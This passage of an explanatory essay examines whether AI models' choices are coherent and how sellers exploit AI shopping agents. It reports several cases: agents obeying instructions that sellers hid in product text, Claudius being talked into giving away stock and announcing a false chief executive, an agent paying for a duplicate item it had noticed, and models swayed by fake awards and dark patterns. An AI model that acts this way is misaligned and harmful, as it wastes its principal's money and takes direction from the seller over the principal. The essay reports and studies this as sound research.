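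Customers with the lowest credit scores came closest to being driven out. Banks wrote off nearly a third of these customers' balances in a year, and people who default usually find it hard to borrow again. The records don't show how many defaulted because of unexpected fees, and many would have lost their jobs in the recession. The card business as a whole earned a return on equity of over 10%, more than five times the average for the financial sector at the time.

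Sellers who profit from mistakes can last a long time. In a survey of 97 Boston health clubs, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically. The ten subscription services in the card-replacement study each had at least half a million subscribers in the data, but the study selected only large services, so it can't show how many others tried the same thing and failed. StubHub tried showing full prices, then went back to revealing fees at checkout because that brought in more money.

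But these profits depend on customers who can keep paying. Many subprime mortgage lenders sold expensive loans to people who didn't understand them, and went bankrupt in 2007 and 2008 when too many of those borrowers stopped paying. A gym can keep collecting $80 a month from a member who never visits, as long as she has a salary and forgets to cancel.

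## How coherent are the choices of current AI models?

Researchers can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same question thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers, so they can look for circular preferences and Dutch books much more directly than in gym or grocery records. But the results depend heavily on how they ask the question.

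### Dividing a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used a method similar to the grocery study's. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, sets of 25 tasks in which it divided 100 points between two goods at varying prices. Depending on the set, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes.

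They scored each set of choices by how far the chooser's budgets would have to shrink before all conflicts disappeared. The shopper who spent £10 each month when the other month's basket would have cost £8 scores 0.8, and someone with no conflicts scores 1. GPT-3.5 averaged at least 0.997 for every pair of goods, while Americans who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

Chen and colleagues then stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets unchanged. GPT-3.5's average score fell to 0.698 for money shared with a stranger and to about 0.9 for the other goods. People's scores fell too, but by less.

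As in the grocery study, a chooser can pass the test without having any preferences. A program that always spends half its points on each good would score 1. GPT-3.5 did respond to prices, but it gave almost equal weight to meat and tomatoes, to today and next month, and to itself and a stranger.

### Choosing between pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, repeated the questions, and fitted a utility with some random noise to each of 500 outcomes.

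In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of options produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). A model that chose at random would produce them in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In more capable models, the fitted utilities also predicted choices better, and preferences between gambles came closer to following expected utility theory.

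Results for newer models are similar. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and reports that rankings fitted to some of their choices predicted 94% of the choices held out. But it reports a gap between these rankings and how the models behaved. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

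Circles are more common in some other judgments. When models judged which of two long answers to a question was better, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

In these tests, a model has to answer "A" or "B", so it can't show that its preferences are incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models without a clear preference often picked the same letter whichever order the options came in. They treated this as indifference and showed that doing so made the utilities fit better. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of models that reason before answering, counts the same behaviour as a violation of completeness. Researchers could distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences by improving one option slightly, like the extra dollar on the Fabergé egg. An indifferent model should then choose the improved option in both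 orders.

Calculating the utilities also requires assuming that each model has a single ranking of the options, with some random noise in its choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven models that anyone can download, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. If a model has a single ranking and all options are equally noisy, then a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

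In one moral dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a circle. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' method can't produce a circle like this, even though it lets the noise vary between outcomes. Chawla and colleagues think an AI model that chooses this way acts like a committee whose members each have a consistent ranking. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better, though this doesn't show that the AI model literally contains several sets of values.

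Models can also contradict themselves as Dora did when she priced the long shot above the bet she preferred. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares the dollar values models put on items with their choices between offers, and finds large inconsistencies. It points out that people are inconsistent too, so a system designer should ask whether a model is less consistent than the people it stands in for.

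### The same question in a different job

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, reworded them and put them in software logs, and the rankings GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave hardly changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 30B and two Llama models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task.

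The overall rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, by a factor of 2.47 for the typical pair. This rate varied most for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by a factor of 3.68, and least for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, by a factor of 1.69.

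This need not be incoherent, since a ghostwriter with stable preferences would also write different things for a teacher and for Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. Preferences that changed with context would matter more in a purchasing agent. If an agent valued the same item at £2.47 when a request came by email and £1 when it came through a web form, a trader could sell the agent the item by email and buy it back for less through the form.

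More capable models seem to be more coherent when the question stays in one format. The evidence on coherence across contexts is more limited, and in this sample of five models it suggests that more capable models are less coherent.

### Random answers near indifference

Under expected utility theory, a chooser who is exactly indifferent between two options may choose at random. If one option is slightly better, picking the other is a small mistake. A model that values A at £10.10 and B at £10, and picks B 40% of the time, loses an average of 4p per choice.

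A trader who can repeat an offer can make more money from this randomness. Suppose a model values two tickets equally, and the trader charges 1p to swap one for the other. The model should always refuse, but if it accepts 45% of the time, 1,000 offers will cost it about £4.50. I count that as incoherence, although the same randomness does almost no harm in a single choice.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) allows for errors sensibly. It tests whether a model's choices on every pair agree with some fixed ranking at least half the time, and then at least 90% of the time. A model that splits 60–40 on a few close pairs can pass the first test but fail the second. A model whose majority choices form a circle fails both.

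In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, to choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks. The models rarely had circular preferences, although Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.857 for transitivity, against at least 0.957 for the others. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse changed every model's odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. This mostly affected how strongly a model preferred one portfolio, not which it preferred, so it would change actual choices only when the choice was already close.

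### Betting against a model's forecasts

Forecasts allow a cleaner test, because probabilities must be consistent whatever a model's preferences are. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models logically related questions in separate queries and calculated the guaranteed profit an arbitrageur could make from the answers. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

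OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed consistency checks on more than half of the pairs made up of an event and its opposite, and on more than half of those that asked the same question in different words. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency, neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved.

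Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share's return the next day falling within a certain range, with each question in a separate session. Their score is the largest value an arbitrageur can guarantee for

min over outcomes j of Σ b(i)[M(i,j) − p(i)], with Σ|b(i)| ≤ 1.

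Here p(i) is the model's probability for event i, and M(i,j) is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The stake b(i) is what a bet on the event pays if it happens, and is negative if the arbitrageur bets against it. Total stakes are limited because the arbitrageur could otherwise multiply any sure profit without end, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) explains.

The bettor who gave rain and no rain a 60% chance each scores 0.1. An arbitrageur can sell her one bet on rain and one on no rain, each paying 50 cents if it wins. He collects 60 cents and pays out 50, for a certain profit of 10 cents. The score also measures how far her probabilities are from being coherent, because to make them coherent she has to change at least one by 10 percentage points or more.

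The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, which is twice the profit from the rain bettor. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent even though it came out in August 2025, so newer models aren't always more coherent. But all the models ran at their default reasoning settings, so the results may not show the best that each can do.

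Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, so its inconsistency wasn't mainly random. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made its forecasts less coherent, and some irrelevant remarks increased the arbitrageur's profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the profit.

How coherent a model appears also depends on the check used. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone when the questions were in English. But on another check, its probabilities moved the wrong way in 29% of comparisons as a quantity in the question increased.

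### From a model to a deployed agent

Nearly all these results come from bare models answering isolated questions. A deployed agent also has fixed instructions, and often a memory, tools such as a calculator, and spending rules. Any of these can change how coherent its choices are.

Fixed instructions keep the agent in one role, which should remove some of the variation that Trhlik and colleagues found. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests testing consistency within such a role. Memory lets an agent compare a new price with one it gave earlier, but it also brings in irrelevant remarks, which a counterparty may have written. If the agent runs as separate copies with no shared memory, a customer can open two conversations to see whether the prices differ.

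Software around the model can also correct its answers. A forecasting system might assign a higher probability to a candidate winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%, even though every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that collects the forecasts for related questions, examines the reasoning behind them, and reconciles them. Unlike the correction that Paleka and colleagues tried, this system made forecasts both more consistent and more accurate.

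An agent that revises its forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose that tonight it puts the chance of rain at 50%, but the forecasts it would make after seeing the morning weather report average 60%, weighted by how likely it thinks each report is. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the largest share of the agent's wealth that a bookmaker could be sure of taking is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between tonight's probabilities and the weighted average of the later ones. Here D is 0.1, so the share is about 9%.

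Spending rules can protect an agent without making its preferences coherent. An agent with circular preferences can't keep trading in a circle if its software blocks it from buying back anything it has sold. A limit of £20 a day on unapproved purchases would cap what a money pump could take, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong printer for £19.

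## Do sellers and rival agents profit from the weaknesses of AI agents?

When an AI agent buys the wrong printer, it wastes the money of its principal (the person or firm it acts for), but the seller gains a sale. Sellers therefore have a reason to find out what makes agents choose a product, such as its position on the page, the wording of its description or how quickly the seller replies. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in simulated markets with no real money at stake.

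### A shop with eight products

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. In each trial, an AI agent bought one product for a customer who had asked only for, say, a good stapler. The listings came from Amazon, but the researchers shuffled their positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure how much each affected the agent's choice.

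Different agents bought different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three favoured cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would, but they sometimes missed small advantages. When the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a lower-rated one in 28.7% of trials. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper listing about 9% of the time.

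The agents also favoured the top row. Allouah and colleagues fitted a model in which the chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U, where U is a score that rises with the product's rating and falls with the logarithm of its price. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and price contributes −1.623 × log(price). A product that moves up a row can therefore multiply its price by

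e^(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.1

and sell as often as before. The multiple is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues kept their price changes fairly modest, so the doubling is probably an extrapolation.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, which suggests they weren't just treating it as a sign of quality, even though many shops list popular products first. An agent is incoherent if its choice between the same two staplers depends on which one is in the top row. A seller can profit from this without knowing about it. He only needs the better spot, though he may have to keep checking which spot that is. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

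Sellers can also reword their product descriptions. For one product in each category, Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI model the product's features and every competitor's sales, and asked it to write a more appealing description without inventing anything. The new descriptions raised market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised an iPhone cover's market share by 23.6 points.

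Buyers may not have lost anything from this. Prices stayed the same, so the rewrites mainly took sales from rival sellers, and an agent that reads a clearer description may choose better.

### What a sentence is worth

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how far a single sentence can sway an agent. They showed AI models two closely matched pairs of headphones, or two coffee machines, and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. With each of six sentences, the models chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the sentence ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The strongest sentence would let a seller charge about $21 more for $100 headphones.

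If 100,000 customers really chose a product, that is useful information, and a coherent shopper might pay more because of it. If the seller made the number up, the seller deceived the agent. But some of the sentences gave the agent no extra information. In one test, one listing stated that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and the other that 1 out of 10 returns it. The first wording produced one of the largest premiums in the study.

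That is incoherent, since only the wording differs. In principle it allows a money pump, just as different prices by email and web form would. But a shopping agent only buys, and a seller who can charge more for every pair has no reason to buy any back.

### The first reply wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent has an order to place, such as crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches for restaurants, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer values a meal that meets all the requirements at twice the average price of the dishes, and any other meal at nothing.

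GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches for each order. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Part of the reason may be that the agents rarely waited for a better offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. If one restaurant immediately offers a meal for $12 and the agent pays before another offers it for $10, the second restaurant gains nothing from its lower price and would do better to respond faster.

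These agents were told to find the lowest price, so accepting the first good offer was a bad way to search, though it isn't incoherent and makes sense if waiting has serious drawbacks. The bias towards the first option may also depend on the set-up. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top row in Allouah and colleagues' shop, but in this market it chose almost evenly between identical restaurants wherever they appeared in the search results.

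Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie about awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller models that anyone can download paid the lying businesses more often. Sellers can also hide instructions to the agent in their text, and some models obey them. In these cases the agent loses because it believes something false or mistakes the seller's words for its principal's. Either mistake can happen to an agent with coherent preferences.

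Newer agents still make expensive mistakes, often ones that sellers did nothing to cause. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each. The agents bought a suitable product only about 57% of the time, though the best two, which ran on recent models from Google and Meta, managed 82%. Each simulated customer had a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, but volunteered only some of them, and many agents failed to find out the rest. When an agent bought an unsuitable product, the seller gained a sale without having caused the mistake.

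Sellers may be able to cause another kind of mistake by making information tedious to find. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop where inspecting a product's details had a cost. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price if their instructions were also vague. An agent can be right to skip a check that costs more than it is likely to save, but a shop that sells a small packet at a high price per gram would still gain from putting the weight on a separate page.

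### A platform and its sellers learn

Sellers in these experiments had little chance to learn from experience how to exploit an agent. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers and the platform that lists their products learn by trial and error, over 20,000 rounds, what earns them the most money.

The buyer in this simulation is a formula rather than a working AI model. It gives each product the score

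αq − βp + B,

where q is quality, p is price, and B is a bonus for a good position, a badge, a persuasive description or a worse product placed nearby for comparison. It usually buys a product with a high score. Affonso based the size of these bonuses on experiments such as Allouah and colleagues', and assumes that position matters far more than ordinary differences in quality and price. The buyer never learns, and there is only one platform. Six sellers decide how much to pay for prominence and how hard to push in their descriptions, while the platform decides how much those payments count in its ranking.

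Affonso compares such a buyer's consumer surplus, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price, with the surplus in a market that ranks products by quality and has no manipulation. Surplus was 27.0% lower when only the platform learned, but 9.6% higher when only the sellers did. Better sellers had higher profit margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so their persuasion steered the buyer towards better products.

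When both sides learned, surplus fell by 37.1%, compared with the 17.4% expected from adding the two effects together. The platform put the sellers who paid the most in the best positions, where persuasive descriptions also worked best. Affonso calls this tacit collusion because nobody in the model communicates or makes an agreement. In separate runs with a fixed ranking rule, the sellers' tactics helped consumers as long as payments counted for no more than two-thirds of the ranking. When the platform ranked by payments alone, those tactics reduced surplus by about 69%.

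Harm is close to an assumption here, since it disappears if the buyer has no biases. Position bias alone produces a 29.4% fall. The more interesting result is that sellers could do little damage while quality still counted in the ranking. How far either result applies to real agents depends on whether their biases are as large and lasting as those in the formula. A single software update reversed one of Gemini's biases, and a customer who noticed poor purchases could switch to another platform or agent.

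### Unequal bargainers

A seller can also take advantage of an agent just by bargaining better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle with one another over real cars, houses and electronic devices. Both agents in a negotiation knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made about 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

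Some agents made unforced mistakes, such as going over budget, paying more than the retail price or selling for less than the wholesale cost. Buyers with bigger budgets also got smaller discounts on the same products, although all buyers had instructions to get the lowest price they could. These agents failed to follow instructions or gave in too early, and an agent can do both even if its preferences obey every axiom.

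The seller's model affected discounts more than the buyer's model did. Discounts varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, found a similar asymmetry in a simpler game. One agent holds $100 and is told to keep it, while the other tries to persuade it to hand some over. Across 1,049 games among 15 agents, which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount handed over, while which agent asked for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. In both studies, the result depended mainly on the agent under pressure to give way.

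The holders that refused the first request tended to lose least, and training could change this behaviour in either direction. When Sadab and colleagues trained one small model on persuasive conversations that contained almost no refusals, the share of its money it gave away rose from 12% to 84%. When they trained another to imitate two agents that never lost anything, its losses fell from 95% to 1%. The losses seem to come from a habit of agreeing rather than a conflict between preferences. Agents can also refuse too often. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but closed so few deals that other models earned more overall.

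### Sixty-nine people and a folding bike

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried this with real goods in December 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees received $100 each to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and people honoured the deals from one of them. In that version, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

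In two of the other versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given an average price of about $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. But the completed deals weren't a random sample, so the price differences may partly reflect Opus being better at finding opportunities.

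People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is perfectly fair, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to rule out a real preference. Even if two-thirds of all users preferred Opus's results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

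Nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent, because people exchanged their goods on the terms reached in a run where Opus represented everyone. The gap between the models is also weak evidence about coherence. Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby for $35 and Opus sold the same one for $65, but an owner who would accept $35 can have perfectly coherent preferences and still want a better negotiator. Agents told to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices their owners had set.

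How agents communicate may also affect how they split the gains from a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines supply-chain bargaining with newer models. With Gemini-3-Flash, the buyer got 51.4% of the gains when agents could talk freely and 45.9% when they could exchange only structured messages. GPT-5.2 showed no detectable difference.

### What an agent gives away by shopping

A seller bargains better if he knows the most a customer will pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could work this out from a conversation with the customer's agent. They gave some agents a specific budget to keep secret. They described the customer to other agents without giving a figure, for example as a consultant who travels often and wants reliable headphones. The customers' limits ranged from $50 to $500. Another AI model then read each conversation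 and guessed the limit.

When the agent had a secret budget, the guess at the customer's limit rose by an average of only $21 for each extra $100 the customer could spend. When the agent had a description of the customer, the guess rose by the full $100, and it was wrong by an average of $48. Deleting every reference to the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations did little to hide the limit, because the agents also revealed it through their questions and reactions to prices. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, meaning that an agent that represents someone faithfully will shop as that person would.

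Despite the name, this has nothing to do with obeying the axioms, since a perfectly coherent agent could leak just as much, and a more faithful one would probably leak more. The customers were also invented, so the experiment shows that one AI model can recognise another's idea of what a consultant would pay, which may not be what real consultants pay. It didn't measure any loss of money. A seller who guesses a customer's limit can charge close to it only if the customer can't easily buy the same headphones elsewhere, as with Laibson's life-saving apple.

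### The shopkeeper who wanted to please

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's offices. The shop lost real money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free snacks. Anthropic also reports that Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

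These losses had different causes. Claudius sold the cubes too cheaply because it didn't know their cost. Ignoring the drinks order was wasteful, since nobody else gained the $85. The discounts are harder to classify. When a customer pointed out that nearly everyone who used the shop qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. Its preferences may have reversed, but it may also have forgotten its decision, or another customer may have persuaded it.

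Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be helpful made it too willing to agree. If so, Claudius, the Claude agent running the shop, may have had fairly consistent preferences that put pleasing customers ahead of making a profit. The owner would then have lost money even though the agent got what it preferred.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting a price. Losing weeks became rare. A second AI agent, brought in as its manager, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most useful changes, and that the manager may have done more harm than good.

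Better tools and newer models didn't make the shop safe from people trying to trick it. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to give the manager a particular name, and Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member was the new chief executive. Anthropic then let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000.

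The customers exploited the shop in the plain sense that they gained what it lost. But they were testers whose job was to find weaknesses, and ordinary shoppers might not spend hours arguing with Claudius. The testers also relied on persuasion and false claims rather than on any conflict in Claudius's preferences.

None of these losses came from trades that formed a cycle. Some employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius for less than the market price. Anyone who succeeded could have resold the gold elsewhere at a profit, but this would have been a money pump only if Claudius had bought it back at a higher price. The agents in Project Deal could both buy and sell, so a cycle was possible there. One of them bought its owner exactly the same snowboard he already had. It had learned his preferences from an interview of less than ten minutes, and presumably nobody had mentioned the first snowboard.

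## Does the evidence on people carry over to deployed AI agents?

Researchers often judge AI agents against an almost all-knowing ideal. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, argues that they should compare agents with the people whose work the agents take over. People make poor purchases too, such as gym memberships they never use, though few would buy a snowboard they already own.

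### People and agents on the same web pages

Some websites use manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave people and six agents 700 tasks on pages with such designs. On 600 artificial pages, the designs worked on agents 60–79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. On copies of 100 real pages, they worked on agents 55–71% of the time and on people 33%. The gap was widest for claims that a product is popular, which swayed five of the six agents about 90% of the time and people 18%. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did worse.

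*SusBench* (2025) found almost no gap between people and agents. It added manipulative designs to live shopping sites and had 29 people and five agents shop there, and both groups avoided the designs about two-thirds of the time. The artificial pages in DECEPTICON can't fully explain the difference between the two results, because the agents that Cuvin and colleagues tested did nearly as badly on the copies of real pages. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

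People may be more swayed by the order of options than most AI agents are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people favoured items near the top of a randomly ordered list more than most AI agents did.

People and agents can also make the same mistake for different reasons. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a website slipped a duplicate item into the shopping cart. Claude 3.7 noticed it and checked out anyway, because removing it wasn't part of the task. Of the people who shopped alone, 70% avoided paying for it. People's mistakes came mostly from habit and skimming. A warning label might therefore help a person who hadn't noticed the problem, but do nothing for an agent that noticed and carried on.

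### What a discovery is worth

Copies of an AI model tend to respond to the same page in the same way, whereas a trick that works on one human shopper may fail on the next. Affonso therefore argues that AI models' biases are much easier to exploit than people's.

Suppose a flaw in a household's choices lets a seller overcharge it by 50 cents on each purchase, and the seller has to spend $1,000 to find the flaw. (These numbers are invented.) A household that makes 200 purchases a year would lose $100 a year. The seller would need ten years to recover the $1,000, and the household's habits would probably change before then, so he doesn't look for the flaw.

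Now suppose an AI model with the same flaw makes a million purchases a year. The seller can collect $500,000 a year, and recovers the $1,000 after 2,000 purchases, which takes less than 18 hours.

If the developer fixes the flaw after a week, the seller collects about $9,600 and keeps about $8,600 after costs. That is 98% less than he would have made in a year, but the search was still profitable.

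This assumes that one seller makes every sale. A shop with 1% of the sales would collect only about $96 before the fix, so it would lose about $900 of the $1,000 it spent finding the flaw. To break even, it would need the flaw to last around ten weeks. A quick fix therefore deters small shops much more than it deters a large platform, or a consultant who can sell the same discovery to a thousand shops. But if finding the flaw costs $10 instead of $1,000, even the small shop makes a profit within the week.

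The real cost could be closer to $10. Buecheler and colleagues used 1,152 trials to work out how much more a seller could charge by adding one sentence to a product description. If each trial costs a tenth of a cent, which is my assumption, testing one sentence costs $1.15 and testing nine costs about $10. They also used such tests to pick the best of nine sentences. When they retested the winning sentence, it supported a price premium about 13 percentage points higher than the average of the nine.

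A seller can run these tests on a model in private, without annoying customers, whereas StubHub had to test showing fees late in the purchase on its own visitors. But a seller who tests a bare model doesn't know what instructions and memory each customer's agent has. An irrelevant remark about a phone battery changed one model's forecasts, so a flaw that appears in testing may not appear in every deployed copy.

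Comparing the model with a single household also exaggerates the difference, because sellers don't study households one at a time. Many people overlook fees that appear late in checkout, so StubHub could use one discovery on all of them. Having many copies of a model matters most for flaws that vary from person to person. A trader who learned the exact prices Dora put on her two bets could use them only on her, but if a model had the same conflict between its prices and its choices, he could exploit every copy. This weakens one of the main reasons money pumps are rare among people, though the trader would still need agents that sell as well as buy.

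### How widely models share a flaw

A sales tactic that works on one model may not work on another, so a seller may have to find new tactics for each. When Buecheler and colleagues added "Only a few left in stock" to one of two equally priced products, GPT-4o chose that product 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 19% of the time. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that a hotel's place in the list had little effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a bias of about 26 percentage points towards the first hotel. A hotel that paid to be listed first would gain a lot from customers who used that model but little from the rest.

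Many models may share other flaws, since developers train them on similar text. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites research showing that when language models get an answer wrong, their errors are highly correlated.

Flaws that AI agents share can also move a whole market, because their errors are less likely to cancel out than those of shoppers with different biases. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026), 15 AI borrowers all saw their options in the same order, and the market's total debt shifted towards whichever action came first. The order made a difference of about $3,800 per market.

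If every agent picks the same haulage company, its lorries fill up and it can raise its prices, which gives the agents a reason to choose another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings respond to the agents' choices. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but how long this agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

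### Tireless traders and unseen losses

Volunteers in money-pump experiments usually escaped after a round or two. An agent with no memory of its earlier trades might never stop, since it wouldn't get tired or feel foolish about buying back what it had just sold. If it lost one cent on each swap and made one swap a second, it would lose $36 an hour, or $288 over an eight-hour night.

But tiredness and embarrassment also cost people money. A tired shopper stops looking for a better price, and an embarrassed one may buy something because the salesman spent an hour with her. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that an agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. For example, it could start haggling in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. Not getting tired helps an agent if it keeps searching for better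 deals, but it does harm if the agent keeps accepting bad trades.

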